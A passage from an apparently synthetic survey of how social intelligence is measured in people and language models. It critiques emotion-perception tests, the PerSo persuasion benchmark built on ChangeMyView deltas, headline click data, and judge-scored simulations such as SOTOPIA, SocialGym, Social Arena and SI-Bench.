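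Part of that correlation reflects the leaders' own skill at the task. Before the group sessions, every leader had solved three similar puzzles alone with all the clues in view. When the researchers controlled for this skill, the correlation with PAGE fell to .26. Even this may slightly overestimate the social part, because three puzzles measure task skill imperfectly. Still, .26 is appreciable for an eight-minute test of artificial faces. It is close to the average correlation between situational judgement tests and job performance, and the outcome here doesn't rely on a supervisor's opinion.

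### Human followers, AI followers and measurement error

The leaders also led six teams of AI followers, which ran on GPT-4o, to see whether a test with AI followers, at $23 per participant, could replace one with human followers, at $114. Leaders' results with AI and human followers correlated at .67, or .81 after correction for measurement error.

The correction works like the one for noisy supervisors' ratings, but allows for noise in both sets of results:

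corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

A leader's average over six teams depends partly on luck, such as who the followers were. The increase from .67 to .81 implies that the square root in the formula is about .83 (.67 / .81). If the two tests were equally reliable, each would have a reliability of .83.

For a company that wants to forecast someone's score with human followers, the raw correlation of .67 is more useful, because the company will have only noisy scores. The correlation corrected for that noise, .81, is a better guide to whether the two tests measure the same ability. When the researchers removed the influence of leaders' task skills, the raw correlation was .52 and the corrected one .69, so the tests share more than puzzle-solving ability.

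The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. Leaders took the tests a day or two apart, so someone who was ill or distracted that week might have done badly on both. That would make the corrected figure too high. The two tests also used the same kind of puzzle, and by Campbell and Fiske's definitions, agreement between such similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity.

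Leaders who expressed more positive emotion got better results from human followers, but this link was weaker with AI followers and not clearly different from zero. PAGE scores also predicted results slightly less well in AI teams (.37, or .16 after allowing for task skill), although neither difference from the human figures was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, AI followers are least useful for measuring the part of leadership that depends on other people's feelings.

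PAGE and the eyes test correlated at .66 in a sample of 741 people. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation was .88, so without that error the tests would rank people in much the same order. But as with supervisors' ratings, the correction doesn't remove shared mistakes. If most people have the same wrong idea of what anxiety looks like, those who hold it will score higher on both tests.

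### Predicting real results with some wrong keys

A rough calculation shows that scores can predict how teams do even if some of the keys are wrong. Suppose that a test has 36 equally good items and a reliability of .70, and that its scores correlate at .20 with team results. If six of the keys are worthless, so that scores on those items are unrelated to ability or anything else, the correlation falls only to about .19. If the six keys are backwards, so that able people are less likely than others to match them, it falls to about .17. An experiment with 255 people can't distinguish .17 from .20, so a sixth of the keys could be backwards without anyone noticing from the team results.

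High scorers on the eyes test improved randomly chosen teams, which would be unlikely if the test measured only guesswork or familiarity with magazine photographs. The scores probably reflect some ability that matters when people work together, and emotion perception is plausibly part of it. The results don't show whether the person in the photograph was distrustful, or how much of the score depends on vocabulary. To check individual answers in the key, researchers would need photographs of people who could report what they had felt, and those reports would have the same weaknesses as the ones in the empathic accuracy studies.

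The link between the eyes test and team results has not been consistent either. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) used the same method with 555 people at a British university. They randomly assigned each manager to four teams with two workers each, and the manager divided three kinds of problem among the team. Eyes-test scores had almost no correlation with how much managers added to their teams beyond what the members' skills predicted. The correlation was −.02 among the 90 managers chosen by lottery and .09 among all 186 managers.

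These figures are compatible with the earlier experiment's estimate of .17, which falls within the 95% intervals for both the lottery managers (about −.23 to .19) and all managers (about −.05 to .23). But the earlier estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from about .04 to .28, so the true link could be very weak.

PAGE did better in the same British experiment. Among the 115 managers who took it, scores correlated at .29 with their teams' average results, while the eyes test had no significant relationship with team results. Weidmann and Xu suggest this is because PAGE uses emotions that faces can express clearly, whereas some of the eyes test's words, such as "cautious", are closer to dispositions. That is plausible, but the .29 correlation includes the effect of the managers' own ability to solve the problems, and the analysis didn't control for fluid intelligence. Weidmann and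 Xu also designed PAGE, so it would be worth having other researchers repeat the comparison.

### How much of social life is in a puzzle?

The teams in these experiments lasted for minutes, and in the first experiment 95% of them consisted entirely of strangers, who introduced themselves and then started on the puzzles. Such teams barely need some of the things that friendship, work and family life depend on, such as keeping a confidence, apologising, or remembering what upset someone last month. A person could therefore be excellent at drawing out teammates' clues to a puzzle but bad at comforting someone who is grieving.

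Weidmann and Deming think their simple tasks may have led them to underestimate the value of a good team player, since real colleagues have more to coordinate and more time to affect one another. The same may not hold for the eyes test, because the ability to judge a stranger's expression could matter most when teammates have just met, before they have learned how a particular colleague looks when worried.

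Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues found some evidence outside the laboratory by looking up 73 of their managers on LinkedIn. Managers who had scored one standard deviation higher in the experiment had received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. This is encouraging for the method, although employers also promote people for reasons other than how well they manage.

The same paper compared South American grocery store managers' scores on the eyes test with their effect on sales. Sales are a good outcome here because no one has to judge how well the manager treated people. Among the 94 managers analyzed, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with performance 0.15 standard deviations lower, which wasn't statistically significant. The company didn't assign managers to stores at random, and many things unrelated to understanding people affect grocery sales,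 but the result doesn't support the idea that the eyes test identifies good managers in general. A test of economic decision-making, in which people assign workers to tasks, did predict performance both in the stores and among the lottery managers.

The experiments also leave out conflict. Everyone in a puzzle team wants the same thing, and a follower who has the missing clue has no reason to hide it. Much of the difficulty in dealing with people arises because they want different things or have already made up their minds.

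## PerSo: interpreted mental states and observed persuasion in one dataset

On ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, people use at least 500 characters to explain an opinion they hold and invite anyone to argue them out of it. If a comment changes the original poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains what changed.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) used these deltas as outcome labels. One poster in the data thought people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One commenter asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would settle blame after a crash. Another commenter, who got the delta, pointed out that a driver going 35 and one who wants to go 65 can't share a lane. Both comments are sensible, and annotators could easily disagree about which is better.

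*PerSo*, which Ali Zamani and colleagues published in October 2026, combines this kind of outcome label with answer keys that a language model wrote by interpreting what posters said. Both come from the same 200 threads, so researchers can compare what each rewards.

### Two kinds of key from one thread

The designers searched threads from January 2024 to October 2025 for posters who had answered two commenters but given a delta to only one. Both answers had to be at least 100 tokens long (roughly 75 words), and the comment that earned the delta had to have more upvotes than the other. The designers then picked 200 of the 872 qualifying threads at random.

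In the persuasion task, a model reads the post and the two comments and rates how persuasive each comment is from 1 to 4, with no ties. It is right if it gives the higher rating to the comment that earned the delta.

For the mental-state questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the belief, emotion and intent expressed in each of the poster's replies. These descriptions are the correct answers, and Gemini wrote three distractors for each, giving 1,200 items. The test-taker sees the post and one comment, but not the poster's reply, and has to predict which description fits that reply.

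In one thread, a commenter argues from medical progress. The poster concedes that medicine needs to advance further but still worries more broadly about people's well-being. The belief item is about this partial change of mind, whereas the persuasion item is only about which comment earned the delta.

### Checking Gemini's interpretations

Three computer science students, who could read the poster's answer, checked a random 10% of the mental-state items. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.91 for belief, 0.62 for emotion and 0.71 for intent. They rated the keys' accuracy between 4.5 and 4.8 out of 5 on average.

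Belief is probably the easiest to identify because people on this forum usually state what they think. Emotion is much less certain. Any two students chose the same emotion on only 70% to 75% of the items, even though they could read the poster's own words.

The instructions to Gemini show how much room there is for interpretation. In one example answer, a poster insists that Reddit and Twitter are essentially the same. The designers call "Frustrated and annoyed", followed by a reason, a bad emotion label because it is too specific, and they give "Resolute" as a good one. But frustration and resolve are different feelings, so the second label isn't just a less specific version of the first.

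The students could choose only among descriptions that Gemini wrote, and nobody asked the posters what they felt. The check shows that the answer keys are mostly reasonable interpretations of what the posters wrote. It is weaker evidence of what the posters felt than the self-reports in Hall and Schmid Mast's study, because people arguing in public may write more calmly than they feel.

The intent items also have a possible shortcut because, as in Social-IQ, the options partly reveal the key. The designers told Gemini to keep the keys abstract and the distractors close to the content of the dialogue. They then used a program to measure how similar in meaning each option was to the post and comment. Picking the most similar option scored only 11.75% on intent, which they took as evidence that similarity doesn't reveal the key. But the key was the least similar option in 49.2% of the items,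 so always picking that option would score almost twice as well as guessing. The weakest model scored 54.5%.

### Good at one task, worse at the other

The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models and of the three students, who took both tests before they checked the answer keys. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| | Persuasion | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
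|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B, without thinking | 76.0 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 34.5 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5 | 76.0 | 35.8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 | 75.0 |
| Students, average | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| Students, best on each task | 75.0 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
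| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Of the three DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores highest on belief, emotion and intent but lowest on persuasion. A company choosing among them would pick a different model depending on which kind of label it trusted. The reversal may be partly due to chance, because V4-Pro trails V3.2 on persuasion by seven points, which is only 14 threads, and its leads on the other tasks are also small.

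Comparing the two Claude models gives clearer evidence that the tasks measure different things. Sonnet 4.6 got 98 more of the 400 emotion items right than Haiku 4.5 did, but only four more of the 200 persuasion items.

Across all 15 sets of model results, the average score on the three mental-state tasks correlates at about .60 with the persuasion score, mostly because the smallest models do badly on both. Without the four sets of results from Gemma 4B, Gemma 12B and Qwen 4B (which has two), the correlation is about .04. A high correlation was unlikely among the remaining models, because they differ little and a persuasion score based on 200 threads has a standard error of about three points. Still, a larger model's mental-state score does little to predict its persuasion score.

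This is odd, because someone who could predict what a poster would believe after each comment should usually know which comment changed the poster's mind. Many belief items may be answerable without knowing whether the comment succeeded. Or models may rate the comments without using the information they use to predict the poster's beliefs.

The human scores are too uncertain to show whether models or people are better at the persuasion task. The best student got 15 of 20 threads right, one percentage point below the top model's 76%, but the 95% interval for that student's accuracy is roughly 51% to 91%. The three students together got 36 of 60 right. If each had a true accuracy of 60%, the best of the three would still score nearly 70% on average by luck. The top model's score is likewise the best of 15 results.

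Zamani and colleagues also had the students rate themselves on a social intelligence questionnaire. The students' ranking on social skills matched their ranking on the persuasion task, but with three students, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

### The longer comment usually wins

In *PerSo*, winning comments average 242 words and losing ones 155. Always choosing the longer comment gives the right answer in 131 of the 200 threads (65.5%), a higher accuracy than in four of the 15 sets of model results, including V4-Pro's.

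To test how much length mattered, the designers removed 33 threads in which the winning comment was more than 4.97 times as long as the losing one. Every model's score fell, but the ranking stayed much the same, and the designers concluded that length had a limited effect. The length rule was right about all 33 removed threads, so without them it gets 98 of the remaining 167 right.

| | All 200 threads | 33 removed threads | 167 remaining threads |
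|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer comment | 131 (65.5%) | 33 | 98 (58.7%) |
| Qwen3.5 397B, without thinking | 152 (76.0%) | 33 | 119 (71.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 124 (62.0%) | 27 | 97 (58.1%) |

Qwen beat the length rule by 21 threads both before and after the removal. Its lead rose from 10.5 to 12.6 percentage points only because fewer threads remained. Qwen was right about every removed thread, so removing them couldn't show whether it had relied on length. The check was also one-sided because it kept threads in which a much longer comment had lost.

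Qwen can't be relying on length alone, because it must have been right about at least 21 of the 69 threads that the length rule gets wrong. A fairer check would combine these 69 threads with 69 in which the longer comment won. The length rule would score 50% on that set, so any higher score would have to come from something other than length.

Length also predicts success in other samples from the forum. Tan and colleagues found that word count alone predicted the winning comment about 60% of the time. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) used 800 of the same pairs, matched by topic. Length predicted the winner with 59.3% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for a language model that chose a winner directly.

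This shortcut differs from the one in Social-IQ, where a model could recognise the right answers even when they belonged to other questions. Long comments may be more persuasive, because they have room for evidence and show that the commenter made an effort. A model that prefers them may therefore have learned something true about the forum, but it can pick them without reading the post or understanding the poster.

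The comments contain useful information besides their length. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer comment in each pair to the length of the shorter one, word count could no longer predict the winner, but comparing each comment's vocabulary with the post's still identified it about 64% of the time. Winning comments shared fewer content words with the post, perhaps because they brought in a new point of view.

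Language models seem to miss this. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had eight models play the poster and decide whether each comment had changed their mind. The models' decisions agreed only weakly with the real deltas, with kappas of 0.079 to 0.178. Longer comments did better with both posters and models, but posters favoured comments with new content, while models favoured ones that stayed close to the post. As in the maths tutoring study, the models agreed with one another much more than with the human labels.

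### What the upvotes add

People differ in what persuades them, so the designers also required the winning comment to have more upvotes than the losing one, as a sign of the community's approval. This makes the outcome label depend partly on consensus again. Anyone who could see the votes would score 100% by choosing the more popular comment. The models don't see the votes, but a model that perfectly predicted what Reddit users like would also score 100%, even without understanding the particular poster.

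The upvote rule excludes threads in which the poster and the crowd preferred different comments. Those threads would show whether a model understands the poster or just knows what is popular. The votes may also depend on the delta, since some readers may upvote a comment because it has already changed the poster's mind.

Posters also have information that the models lack. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) notes that the forum shows how many deltas a commenter has earned, so a poster may take a commenter with many deltas more seriously. Timing also seems to matter. Tan and colleagues found that, in threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth.

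Models might have memorised the results, because the threads are public. Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on older threads by telling a model that the text came from ChangeMyView and explaining how deltas work. This should have helped if the model had memorised who won, but its accuracy changed by only −0.1 percentage points. The result is some evidence against memorisation, though only for one model and those threads.

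### What a missing delta means

A delta is good evidence that a comment had an effect, because the poster has to explain what changed. A missing delta is much weaker evidence of no effect because, as *PerSo* acknowledges, a comment may affect the poster without earning one. The poster might also have changed their mind after reading the first comment, so the second could have little effect.

The label also doesn't show how much people changed their minds. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes people who abandon their view, people who modify it and people who concede a good point without changing their mind. It treats the delta as a yes-or-no signal that probably misses many smaller shifts. Chen and colleagues say that a comment counts as a failure in their data if it persuaded the poster only after further discussion.

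Asking people for their opinion before and after they read an argument would capture smaller changes. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) also uses a dataset that does this with a seven-point scale, and another that records how much money people gave to charity after a conversation. The donation records don't depend on people reporting their opinions accurately.

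Whether a comment persuades depends on the reader as well as the comment. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that comments with deltas tended to come from people whose values were already closer to the poster's. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue that people with the same stated beliefs can need different reasons to change their minds because their experiences differ. A post averaging 449 words gives a model some idea of the poster, but it may leave out the experience that most affects which reasons would persuade them.

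This limits how high anyone could score. Suppose in every thread, 80% of the people who might have written the same post would give the delta to one comment and 20% to the other. Even a perfect judge of people would then score only 80%. Nobody knows the real figure for these threads, so Qwen's 76% could be close to the best possible score or well below it.

### A cleaner outcome from randomised headlines

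Some of these problems disappear when researchers can randomise who sees what. The news site Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen visitors and recorded how many clicked. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used 2,892 pairs of these headlines to test language models. In one pair, 1.20% of the people who saw "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" clicked on it, compared with 0.27% for a headline about why nobody calls Batman crazy, although he has PTSD.

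The article and picture were the same and readers were randomly assigned a headline, so a commenter's reputation or early posting can't explain the difference. The label also doesn't depend on one reader's tastes, though it applies only to Upworthy's audience.

When Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, which headline it would click, it picked the one that got the most clicks 53.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, scored 72.1%. After training on click data from earlier headline tests, the small model scored 86.5%. The headlines had contained enough information, but the small model had lacked data on how this audience behaved. Before training, it tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, although these got fewer clicks.

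A model can therefore score high on an outcome label because it has learned from one audience. This is useful to an editor writing for that audience, but the score is weak evidence of general social intelligence. Learning which headlines Upworthy's readers clicked probably did not make the small model better at comforting a friend.

### Persuasive, honest and kind

A delta records that a comment changed someone's mind, whether or not it should have. A commenter could earn one with an invented statistic if the poster believed it. Even a perfect record of who persuaded whom would not distinguish that comment from an equally persuasive honest one.

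Labruna and colleagues had models score comments on six persuasion strategies, including giving reasons for a claim, attacking someone's reputation, distraction and manipulative wording. Choosing the comment with the higher average score identified the winner about 61% to 63% of the time. Because the average combines all six strategies, this result doesn't show that manipulation works, but it does show that researchers can try to predict persuasion without separating fair methods from unfair ones.

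On ChangeMyView, good manners don't seem to make comments less persuasive. Tan and colleagues found that winning comments used calmer language. Arnaudo and colleagues found that a confrontational tone went with fewer deltas, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the forum is a favourable setting for good manners, because its moderators enforce rules on discussion and its posters have agreed to consider other views. Flattery or pressure might work better on people who haven't. Clicks are a worse guide to good conduct because, as Jung and An point out, readers may click on clickbait even if they dislike it.

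Choosing an outcome also involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide which result matters. In the Flemish admission exam, for example, a physician's patient refuses painkillers. Exaggerating how well they work might be the best response if the outcome label records whether she takes them, but the worst if it records whether she is in less pain and still trusts the physician a year later. In *PerSo*, the goal is to change the poster's mind, even if the poster was right to begin with. Its designers accept that persuasive success alone doesn't establish social wisdom.

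### Choosing a comment and holding a conversation

The persuasion task gives the model two finished comments to compare, so the model never has to think of an argument. A model could recognise the better comment but be unable to write it, or write persuasive comments but be poor at comparing other people's.

Persuasion often takes more than one comment. A commenter can ask what evidence would change the poster's mind, notice which point the poster avoids, or apologise for a misreading. Tan and colleagues found that commenters who had some back-and-forth with the poster did better than those who wrote only once, but had almost no chance of a delta after about five replies. A choice between two finished comments can't test whether a commenter recognises when another argument won't help.

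## SOTOPIA and later simulations: social success scored by judges

SOTOPIA tests whole conversations instead of choices between finished comments. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to help write 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Two agents, usually language models, each play a character with a private goal. They alternate for up to 20 turns, in which they can speak, gesture, act or leave, and then a judge reads the conversation and scores them both. There are no preset correct replies, so the scores depend on how well the judge thinks the conversation went.

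### One phone and two target prices

In one scenario, Zane is selling a new Samsung Galaxy S8 for $650. His private target is $610, and the buyer, Giselle, has a private target of $454. No price meets both targets, and each player gets a bonus for beating their own and a penalty for missing it badly. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at $454, so any concession took it over its target. A human buyer pointed out that a private sale comes without a warranty and offered $400.

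Suppose they settle at $520. The judge then scores Giselle on seven scales. The scores below are invented but follow the instructions Zhou and colleagues gave their judges.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge asks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far did Giselle get towards $454? | 5 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did Giselle act naturally and in character? | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did Giselle learn anything new and important? | 2 |
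| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did Giselle give away anything private? | 0 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Do the two get on better or worse than before? | 0 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did Giselle break a norm or a law? | 0 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | Did Giselle gain or lose materially? | 1 |

The overall score is the average, here 2.4. The instructions include some examples. Reaching an agreement, for instance, scores 0 or 1 for the relationship, because 5 is for something like strangers becoming best friends. But no formula turns $520 into a goal score. One judge might give 3 for missing the target by $66, and another 7.

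The average also gives some dimensions much more influence than others. GPT-4 scored about 1.4 points higher overall than MPT-30b-chat, the weakest of the four models tested, and 82% of that lead came from goal completion, believability and knowledge. Scores for secrets and social rules were close to zero for every model, so they hardly affected the ranking.

### How closely GPT-4 matched human raters

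Zhou and colleagues had two people rate each of 222 conversations and gave GPT-4 the same instructions. The results are dated because the judge is from 2023. The first two columns give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score, and the last gives the agreement between the human raters.

| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people | Kappa between human raters |
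|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | .71 | .78 | .38 |
| Financial benefit | .62 | .34 | .71 |
| Relationship | .56 | .49 | .16 |
| Believability | .45 | .27 | .20 |
| Knowledge | .33 | .19 | .37 |
| Social rules | .33 | .42 | .75 |
| Secrets | .22 | not reported | .95 |

GPT-4's scores matched human scores best on goal completion, which is often fairly clear from the conversation. On relationships, human raters agreed so little with each other that GPT-4 had little consistent judgment to match. Their kappa was .16. The researchers calculated it by dividing each scale into five equal bands and assuming that raters would agree by chance one time in five, so two people put a relationship score in the same band only about a third of the time.

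The .95 for secrets is much less impressive than it looks. If characters seldom reveal a secret, raters who almost always give 0 will almost always agree, and this version of kappa doesn't correct for one category being so common. GPT-4 tended to be more lenient than people about secrets and social rules, and giving it detailed definitions of each part of the scale didn't help.

Zhou and colleagues chose raters partly by how well their scores on a trial conversation correlated with the researchers' own, and accepted 43 of 235 workers. Rejecting those with low correlations must have removed some careless people, but it may also have removed careful people who saw the conversation differently.

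Still, the human ratings support one of the main findings, that people did better than GPT-4 at achieving their goals in 20 especially hard scenarios. When people and GPT-4 talked to each other, GPT-4 as judge gave the people an average of 5.95 for goal completion and gave GPT-4 4.85. Human raters gave 6.53 and 5.25, so at least here, using GPT-4 as the judge didn't hide its weakness as a negotiator.

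### An agreed price and a preserved relationship

A program can extract some results directly from a simulation, such as whether the characters agreed on a price and what it was, but not whether they still like each other. In another SOTOPIA scenario, someone asks a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. The transcript shows whether the partner agrees, but a judge has to infer whether the partner resents being asked. The relationship score based on that inference is an annotator's label, applied after a conversation instead of before a test. On ChangeMyView, by contrast, the person whose mind changed reports the change by awarding a delta.

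When models play both characters, there is no later meeting that could show that the judge's score was wrong. The partner has no feelings beyond what the text implies. When people play, researchers could at least ask them whether they would want to deal with the other person again.

Recorded outcomes also have limits. A simulated sale may close at $520, but a real seller might have walked away. In SOTOPIA, weaker partners lowered other models' scores, so even a correctly recorded outcome partly reflects the partner's ability.

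He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, avoid judges by using 22 games, including bargaining and Werewolf, whose rules decide who wins. They then had a judge score the same games with SOTOPIA's rubric, and it favoured the actual winner in 92.5% of comparisons between players, counting ties as half. This is good evidence that a judge can recognise a win, but judges are least needed where rules already decide the winner.

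Rules can also measure secret-keeping. In the game Chameleon, players must hint at a secret word without revealing it to an opponent hidden among them, so a program can detect leaks by searching what they say for the word. GPT-5-mini never gave the word as a clue, but said it in the later discussion in 70% of games.

Someone still has to choose what counts as success. In the bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half the tokens. This counts against the model because the player with more tokens wins, but a person who cared only about getting some tokens might reasonably have accepted.

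Judging errors matter more when developers train models on the scores, an approach *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) explored with GPT-4's ratings. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) notes that several later projects validated their methods only on SOTOPIA and its hard scenarios. A higher score from the same judge doesn't show whether a model trained on that judge's ratings has learned to negotiate better or to produce what the judge rates highly.

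### SocialArena: which reply is better?

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to human judges, at a cost of $132,400. Fifteen models each wrote a single in-character reply to each scene. In one scene, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie, who stayed behind, has worked three weekends in a row and was answering emails at 2 a.m. The model writes what Alex says next.

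The model first describes what the characters seem to feel and want, then writes Alex's reply, to which Jamie never responds. Annotators compare two models' answers and choose one of four labels: A is better, B is better, both are good or both are poor. At least three people label each pair. The researchers use the majority label and discard pairs on which all three disagree.

To test model judges, the researchers had three experts label and cross-check 152 cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max matched the expert label on 43% to 45% of them, compared with 84% for human annotators.

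Guessing at random among four labels would give 25%. Across the whole dataset, 43.6% of votes went to B, so if the 152 cases have a similar mix, a judge that always answered "B" would have done about as well as the four models.

The human figure of 84% may also be unrepresentative of the full dataset. There, all three annotators agreed on 39% of cases and exactly two agreed on 53%, so a pair of annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average. But two people who each match the experts on 84% of cases must agree with each other on at least two thirds of them, so the 152 cases were probably clearer than usual, or the people who labelled them were better than average. The annotators had also studied worked examples and received feedback from reviewers, who removed the work of anyone whose pass rate was too low.

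These points don't explain why the model judges did badly on cases where people mostly agreed, but they do affect how to interpret the 84%. The annotators had learned a particular standard, under which, for example, a compromise loses if it makes the character look weak and causes trouble later. Matching the experts shows that someone can apply that standard. A model judge that matched them could replace expensive annotators, but its verdicts would be no better than theirs as evidence of which reply Jamie would have welcomed.

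Other comparisons put model judges closer to people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness on 300 samples of model behaviour. Agreement was substantially better for each model's average, because errors on single samples partly cancel out. In *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of agents with emotions, model judges and linguists reached an alpha of .825 when the researchers pooled all the dimensions, but no more than .73 on any single one. Pooling can raise agreement because it also counts agreement about which dimensions usually receive higher scores.

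### SI-Bench: real conversations without the next message

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) contains 2,221 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Each ends with a message that is hard to answer, such as a rejection, a sarcastic remark or a test of the other person's commitment. Eight models and one graduate student with a background in psychology wrote replies to 312 of the conversations.

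Three other graduate students gave each reply 0, 5 or 10, and the researchers averaged their scores. Krippendorff's alpha was .712, which is respectable for such a subjective task. Averaging doesn't force a majority where there isn't one, but it hides disagreement. A reply that gets 0, 5 and 10 has the same average as one that all three gave a 5.

The human writer averaged 6.40 and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.94. These scores depend on the scoring guide, under which a fluent, safe reply that tends to be passive or defensive gets 5. To get 10, a reply has to guide the conversation actively and convey "social value and personal charisma". Some people on a dating or friendship app may like that, and others may prefer a plain answer. The alpha shows that the annotators applied the guide fairly consistently, but the people who sent the difficult messages never saw the replies and might not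 have agreed with the guide.

SI-Bench also scores understanding a message separately from replying to it. The models explained the other person's motives, reasons and feelings, and annotators scored the explanations. Six of the eight models scored higher on average than the human writer, although the human wrote the best replies. The models' understanding scores correlate at about .50 (calculated from the published averages) with the quality of the replies they wrote without first explaining the situation. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to very strong. All eight did worse in direct comparisons when they reasoned through the situation before replying.

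### Do multiple-choice scores carry over to conversation?

*SocialGym* (He et al.) gives the most direct figures, comparing ten models' game ratings with their scores on ToMBench and FANToM, two multiple-choice tests of what characters know and believe. It also includes MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, for comparison.

| Game rating | ToMBench | FANToM | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
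| All competitive games | .89 | .83 | .79 |
| Hidden-role games, such as Werewolf | .90 | .87 | .81 |
| Simple strategic games, such as Chicken | .38 | .47 | .56 |
| Economic games | −.09 | .41 | −.05 |

The first two rows support multiple-choice tests less strongly than they appear to, because general knowledge predicts the ratings almost as well. The ten models, all from the GPT, Gemma and Qwen families, also vary greatly in size. Larger models tend to do better at most things, which could produce much of the correlation without any specifically social ability. The near-zero correlation for economic games is also uncertain. With ten models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −.7 to .6, and the rating is based on only two games.

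The secret-keeping results are more informative. FANToM tests whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation, so its scores should predict how well models keep secrets. In two of the games, FANToM scores correlated with secret-keeping at .85 and .91, compared with .34 to .51 for the two general knowledge tests.

In these games, every player is a model. Zhou and colleagues let people talk to only one model, GPT-4, so their study can't show whether the models that do best with simulated partners also do best with people. They also don't report how SOTOPIA scores correlate with scores on a multiple-choice social test, although they note that Llama 2 did worse than GPT-3.5 in conversation despite matching or beating it on several written language tests. The leadership experiment compared simulated partners with real ones, but it tested people instead of models.

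In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four methods that raise models' scores on multiple-choice tests about mental states also made GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B better to talk to. The improved models weren't significantly better at joint tasks such as maths and coding. In simulated counselling, the best versions of GPT-4o scored 7.58, compared with 7.37 for the original model, a small but statistically significant gain.

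Then 100 people each talked to one family of models about a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work. In each of three rounds, they ranked anonymous replies from the original and improved versions, and the conversation continued from their favourite. Among the four versions of GPT-4o, the original had an average rank of 2.53 and the best improved version 2.43, where lower is better and random ranking would give 2.50. The differences weren't significant in either family.

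Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too subtle for people to notice. The sample may also have been too small to detect a slight preference. The study compares only a few versions of two models, so it can't show how well multiple-choice scores predict people's preferences across models. But the replies were meant for the people who ranked them, so their rankings are better evidence about those replies than a stranger's scores would be.
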